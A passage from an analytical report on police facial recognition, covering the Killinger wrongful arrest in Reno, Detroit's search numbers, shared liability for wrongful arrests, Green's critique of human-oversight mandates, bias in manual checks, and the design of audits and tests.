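| Maryland | No probable cause | Depends on whether the line-up counts as independent |
| Detroit settlement | No line-up and no warrant request | No warrant request |
| Western Australia, live alerts | No arrest and no use of police powers | Not the situation the rule covers |

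### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit's police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Biometric Update attributes part of the decline to the settlement. Searches were already declining before 2024, and Woodruff's arrest and the lawsuits may have made detectives more cautious even without the new rules.

Fewer searches give the police fewer chances to accuse the wrong person, but that does not mean each search has become safer. Suppose one search in 50 leads to a wrongful arrest, both before and after the settlement. The police would then average two wrongful arrests per 100 searches, but the nine searches in 2025 would have an 83 percent chance of producing none. Even if none of those nine led to a wrongful arrest, the true rate could be as high as 28 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

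The types of crime behind the searches may also have changed. Of the nine searches in 2025, three concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies. Detectives may work harder to corroborate a match in a murder case. To find out whether the rules prevent errors, the city would have to record how many matches detectives drop because other evidence contradicts them.

Only one of the nine searches produced a lead. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, welcomes the low numbers and wants the technology to remain a last resort. Nobody has counted the crimes that more searches might have solved. All nine searches were for Black males. Since false candidates usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, any remaining errors would probably mostly affect Black men and boys.

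## Who is responsible when the decision is wrong

A wrongful arrest after a face search usually results from mistakes by several people. The software returns the wrong person, a reviewer accepts the match, an investigator doesn't check where that person was at the time of the crime, and a judge signs the warrant. The reviewer, the investigator and the judge can each fairly point out that someone else could have prevented the arrest.

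### Who controls each source of error

| Who | What they control | How they can contribute to a wrongful arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The algorithm and what the screen displays | Sells software that makes more errors for some groups, or displays a score that looks like a probability |
| Buyer | The choice of product and the images it searches | Buys on the strength of tests with much better photographs |
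| Whoever sets the threshold | How many strangers reach the reviewer | Lowers it without knowing how many strangers reviewers accept |
| Reviewer | The judgement of the two faces | Accepts a look-alike, or passes on a match without mentioning doubts |
| Investigator | The search for corroboration | Treats the resemblance as proof, or leaves out contrary evidence |
| Supervisor | Approval, training and workload | Approves an arrest without asking what else links the suspect to the crime |
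| Judge | The warrant | Signs without asking how police identified the suspect |

On the PND, the Home Office buys the software, the National Police Chiefs' Council sets the threshold, and police forces employ the reviewers and investigators. A low threshold returns more of the wrong people, and the reviewers have to reject them even though they did not choose the threshold.

Someone can help cause an error without having a duty to prevent it, and can fail in a duty without being legally liable. Suppose a PND search returns a man who looks like the shop attacker, the operator accepts him as a match, and police arrest him although he was at work during the attack. The developer's algorithm helped cause the arrest, but the investigator, not the developer, had a duty to find out where the man was. Even so, the man may not be owed compensation. In England and Wales, the arrest of an innocent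 person can be lawful, provided the officer had reasonable grounds to suspect him and to think the arrest necessary. If the arrest was unlawful, the chief constable is liable for what the officer did, even without having heard of the case.

Under American law, a city is not liable for a wrongful arrest just because it employs the officer. The person arrested must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation of their rights. A failure to train officers counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, and proving this usually takes a pattern of similar cases. Officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Cities cannot claim it, so a court can spare an officer and still hold the city liable. The judge who signed the warrant has absolute immunity.

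A judge can also check only what the police disclose. In an Ohio murder case, a detective got a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert after a face search pointed to him. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by defence lawyers and civil liberties groups, says the detective knew the result was only a lead but removed every mention of the technology from his affidavit. Police found a gun that they say was the murder weapon. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, a trial judge excluded the evidence from the home search because police had concealed how they identified Tolbert, and prosecutors appealed.

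Excluding evidence gives police a reason to be open with judges. But it can also keep genuine evidence against a guilty person out of court, and it doesn't help someone like Angela Lipps, whose case never reached trial.

### The arrest of Jason Killinger

In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, as he was leaving. The casino's live facial recognition had matched him to a man previously banned for falling asleep on the premises. Staff called the police, and a rookie officer, Richard Jager, arrested Killinger for trespassing. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence that showed his name and photograph and met the federal Real ID standard.

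Jager reviewed the match himself and got it wrong. In an exchange recorded by his body camera and quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, he tells Killinger that the software "says it's a 100% match". He then says that any reasonable person who looked at the pictures, including the one on the licence, would conclude that they showed one man with two identities.

The licence should have made Jager doubt the match, but he thought Killinger might have an accomplice at the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles. He also noticed that Killinger's height differed from the licence by a couple of inches, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*, but shoes could largely explain that difference.

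A calculation using partly invented figures shows how much the licence should have counted. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director testified to a false positive rate of around 10 percent, while a former security officer put it closer to 50 percent. If both figures are the share of alerts that are wrong, the odds that an alert is correct are 9 to 1 on the director's figure and even on the officer's. Suppose that one banned man in 200 would carry a genuine licence with his own photograph and someone else's name, and that almost every innocent customer would carry a genuine licence in a name other than the banned man's. The licence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1/200, which lowers the chance that Killinger was the banned man to about 4 percent on the director's figure and 0.5 percent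 on the officer's.

The former security officer also says he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent, some for people who looked nothing like the banned person. He is one witness, and the director disputes his estimate. But if he is even partly right, a score of 100 at the Peppermill was weak evidence of a match, and Jager could not have known that from the alert.

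Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the software and the licence. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was. Fingerprints are a good check on a face match, but police need probable cause before they arrest someone, and here they used the arrest to look for it. Killinger was in custody for about four hours, according to This Is Reno, a local news site.

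Later reviewers caught the mistake. A lawyer in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to Detective Monique Sheahan. She watched body camera footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

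A policing expert hired by Killinger's lawyers argues that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man.

### Jager's responsibility and the city's

Killinger's lawyers write in their amended complaint that Jager "took full responsibility for the wrongful arrest" when he testified in January 2026. By their account, he agreed that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that he had none. He also apologised and said he had received no training on the technology.

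The rest of his testimony points to the police department. Jager said that he had made as many as hundreds of such arrests, and that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. The department had no policy on the subject. City lawyers wrote in court filings that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the Peppermill to help identify suspects. Kathryn Nance, the police chief at the time, said it was not essential to train officers on facial recognition. In September 2025, two years after the arrest, the department held a training session which taught that facial recognition alone is not probable cause.

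In March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, but she did not decide whether it was liable. His lawyers have since asked her to find the city liable without a jury trial. The ACLU and the Innocence Project support them, arguing that the lack of training makes the city responsible.

Killinger's lawyers cite the casino's records to show a pattern. They say the records involve nearly 1,000 people a year whom casino employees could take to court on criminal charges without police oversight. That number shows that Killinger's treatment was routine, but it doesn't measure wrongful arrests, because many of those people may have been trespassing. The court will need to know how many were not.

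The casino has settled with Killinger. The news reports do not name the maker of the software.

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a similar pattern. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

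Jager fits this description in some ways. He did not choose the software, set its threshold or know how often it was wrong. Nobody had trained him, and his sergeant told him to make the arrest. The casino, the software company and the police department would have avoided scrutiny if the case had ended with his apology.

But Elish's idea depends on the operator having little control, and Jager had a lot of control over the arrest. He was holding a licence that contradicted the match. He could have questioned the casino's staff about the banned man, asked to see footage of him, or let Killinger go and investigated the suspected fraud later. An officer doesn't need to understand algorithms to see that a government identity document counts for more than a casino's alert. Elish's idea better explains why an untrained officer trusted the score than why he dismissed the licence.

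Blaming Jager has also not protected the city so far. His testimony about custom and training is part of the evidence against the city. A PND operator who loses her job for accepting a close look-alike, at a threshold somebody else lowered, would be a clearer case of a moral crumple zone.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review can shift blame onto operators. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including Washington State's facial recognition law, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

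Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make faulty algorithms acceptable without fixing them. These policies let governments use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees each one. But most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, because they accept wrong answers and override correct ones. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

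He accepts both human involvement and algorithms in these decisions, but wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before using it. An agency would first publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after it was approved through a democratic process. Under such a rule, a police force that says trained operators check every match would also have to show how many false matches they catch.

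Some of Green's evidence applies poorly to facial recognition today. He cites US judges who overrode risk scores to detain more defendants before trial. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but an agency can test its facial recognition reviewers on pairs with known answers. He also cites early trials in London, in which police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The Metropolitan Police's alerts are now nearly always correct, so the same trust would cause far fewer mistakes per alert.

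Review also catches many errors. Even the untrained volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested rejected most false matches. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. Sheahan's comparison of two men on video exposed the error in Reno. White, Towler and colleagues call human intervention "necessary, but not sufficient" in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, their 2021 written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee.

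People who want to challenge a decision also need a person they can question or persuade. Killinger's lawyers could question Jager under oath, which is how they learned about the department's custom and the missing training. A person at the scene can also listen to an explanation and change the decision, as Jager could have done. Naming a decision-maker gives the accused someone to blame, but it improves their chance of avoiding arrest only if that person has the authority to say no and enough information to know when to.

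These replies justify keeping reviewers, and Green's proposal would keep them wherever the evidence shows that they help. The proposal has a more serious problem, which is that police can use facial recognition without adopting a system of their own. Reno's police relied on a casino's software, so the department had no purchase to justify. In New Orleans, officers sent photographs to Project NOLA, a private camera network. According to the ACLU, which opposes the practice, the police department dismissed complaints about those officers on the grounds that their requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. A rule like Green's would have to cover every match that police act on, whoever ran the search.

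Public approval does not guarantee good evidence either. A city council could approve a system because of the vendor's laboratory results, or because voters are worried about shoplifting. The requirement to publish evidence about the reviewers would probably prevent more errors than the vote.

### Manual checks as a remedy for bias

The British Home Office relies on manual checks as a safeguard against bias in the PND search, but has not measured whether they reduce the differences between groups. This is close to what Green criticises.

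Human checks can greatly reduce the number of false matches without reducing the relative inequality between groups. At a threshold of 0.75, the National Physical Laboratory's searches for people not in the gallery returned a stranger in 38.5 percent of searches for Black women and 3.2 percent for White women. If operators ran 1,000 such searches for each group, and each search returned at most one stranger, they would see about 385 strangers in the searches for Black women and 32 in those for White women. If they accepted 10 percent of strangers whatever their race, about 39 and 3 false matches would remain, and the ratio would still be about 12 to 1.

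| | Searches for Black women | Searches for White women |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers returned per 1,000 searches | 385 | 32 |
| Strangers accepted if operators accept 10 percent in both groups | about 39 | about 3 |
| Share that operators could accept to leave about 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

The checks remove 90 percent of the false matches, but the false match rate for Black women is still 12 times the rate for White women. To remove the gap, operators would have to be 12 times less likely to accept a false match for Black women than for White women. If they found Black women's faces harder to compare and accepted 20 percent of those false matches instead of 10 percent, the gap would double to 24 times.

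*A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues, 2020) found little empirical evidence that a human reviewer makes facial recognition fairer or more accountable. It warns that a reviewer could make it less fair because of the other-race effect, people's tendency to be worse at recognizing faces of races other than their own.

To justify relying on manual checks, the Home Office would need evidence from working operators judging real PND candidate lists with known answers, at the threshold forces actually use. The results would need to show, for each demographic group, how many strangers the operators accept and how many true matches they reject. Both numbers matter because an operator who rejects nearly every Black candidate would accept few Black strangers but would also fail Black victims whose attackers were Black. The test would have to be large. By the 3/*n*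 rule, to show that they accept no more than 0.8 percent of strangers in one group, operators would have to correctly reject all of about 360 different false candidates from that group.

The Home Office should also compare its policy with using a higher threshold followed by the same manual checks. Reviewers may well reject most of the extra wrong candidates that the lower threshold returns, but the Home Office still needs to know whether the additional true matches justify the false ones that reviewers miss, and who is wrongly matched. The police chiefs who chose the threshold are responsible for answering both questions, because an operator with a single candidate list cannot see the effect on a whole group.

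### Records of each search

When a match is wrong, investigators can find the cause only if someone recorded each step at the time. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the bank's memo to police did not name the person who ran the search.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original probe and every edited version | Whether cropping or sharpening changed the face |
| Software version, gallery and threshold | Whether the error came from an old algorithm or a lowered threshold |
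| The full candidate list with scores and ranks | Whether other candidates looked equally good |
| Each reviewer's judgement before any discussion | Whether the second reviewer really agreed or just followed the first |
| What the investigator received | Whether a doubtful lead became an "identification" on the way |
| Corroboration, including evidence against the match, with dates | Whether police checked before or after the arrest |
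| The outcome of the case | Whether the match was right |

The dates matter because corroboration found after an arrest cannot have justified it. Jager's department could truthfully record that it took steps to verify Killinger's identity, since the purpose of the arrest was to check fingerprints.

Keeping a full candidate list also creates a privacy problem, because it stores the faces of up to 49 people whom the reviewer rejected, alongside details of a crime they had nothing to do with. An agency should restrict who can open these lists and delete them once the case and any appeal are over. Deleting them right after the search would destroy the evidence of how an error happened.

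Many agencies rely on a written warning instead. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's model policy says that search results are not positive identification and do not establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Police in Sparks, next to Reno, plan to put a similar disclaimer on correspondence about face searches and to limit access to five employees. This is an improvement on Reno, which had no policy in 2023. But the detective in the Tolbert case had also received a warning, and a disclaimer provides no record of whether the reader followed it.

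### Tests of the whole system, and audits

White and colleagues told Parliament in 2021 that the accuracy of human operators had not been reported in tests of live facial recognition. They want agencies to test the software and its users together, with images and procedures from the agencies' own casework. They also recommend using validated face-matching tests to choose operators and monitor them over time.

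Suppose an agency runs 1,000 test searches through its normal procedure, all for people who are not in the gallery. The software returns strangers in 300 searches, and the operators accept a stranger in 30 of those. The investigators then receive the 30 matches in realistic case files and drop 24 after checking alibis and records, which leaves six innocent people who would face arrest.

Testing the software alone would give an error rate of 30 percent, and a proficiency test might show that operators fail on 10 percent of lists. Neither test measures the final error rate of 0.6 percent or shows where to improve it. Halving the operators' errors would reduce the six arrests to three. Raising the share of wrong matches that investigators drop from 80 to 95 percent would reduce them to one or two. This agency might therefore gain more from training detectives than from buying a better algorithm.

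Such tests are hard to make realistic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that even minor changes to the screen altered how participants behaved, so operators should take the test on the software they use every day. People who know they are taking a test may also be more careful. The researchers recommend simulations as a first step because studies of working systems are expensive and can harm the people whose faces those systems search.

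Audits of real cases can then show whether everyday practice matches the test. Because wrongful arrests are rare, a random sample of all searches is a poor way to find them. If one search in 1,000 led to a wrongful arrest, an auditor who read 300 random files would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. It would be better to examine every case in which police arrested someone after a face search and later released them without charge or dropped the charges. Many British forces lack the information to do this.

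Auditors also have to be independent of the officers they examine. A detective in Reno's police department worked out what had gone wrong but was ordered not to write it down. White and colleagues recommend that specialist staff be accountable for the whole system, from the choice of algorithm to the tasks left to people. Those staff could stop a search programme when tests show that its reviewers accept too many false matches. An operator reviewing one candidate list or an officer investigating one suspect cannot do that.
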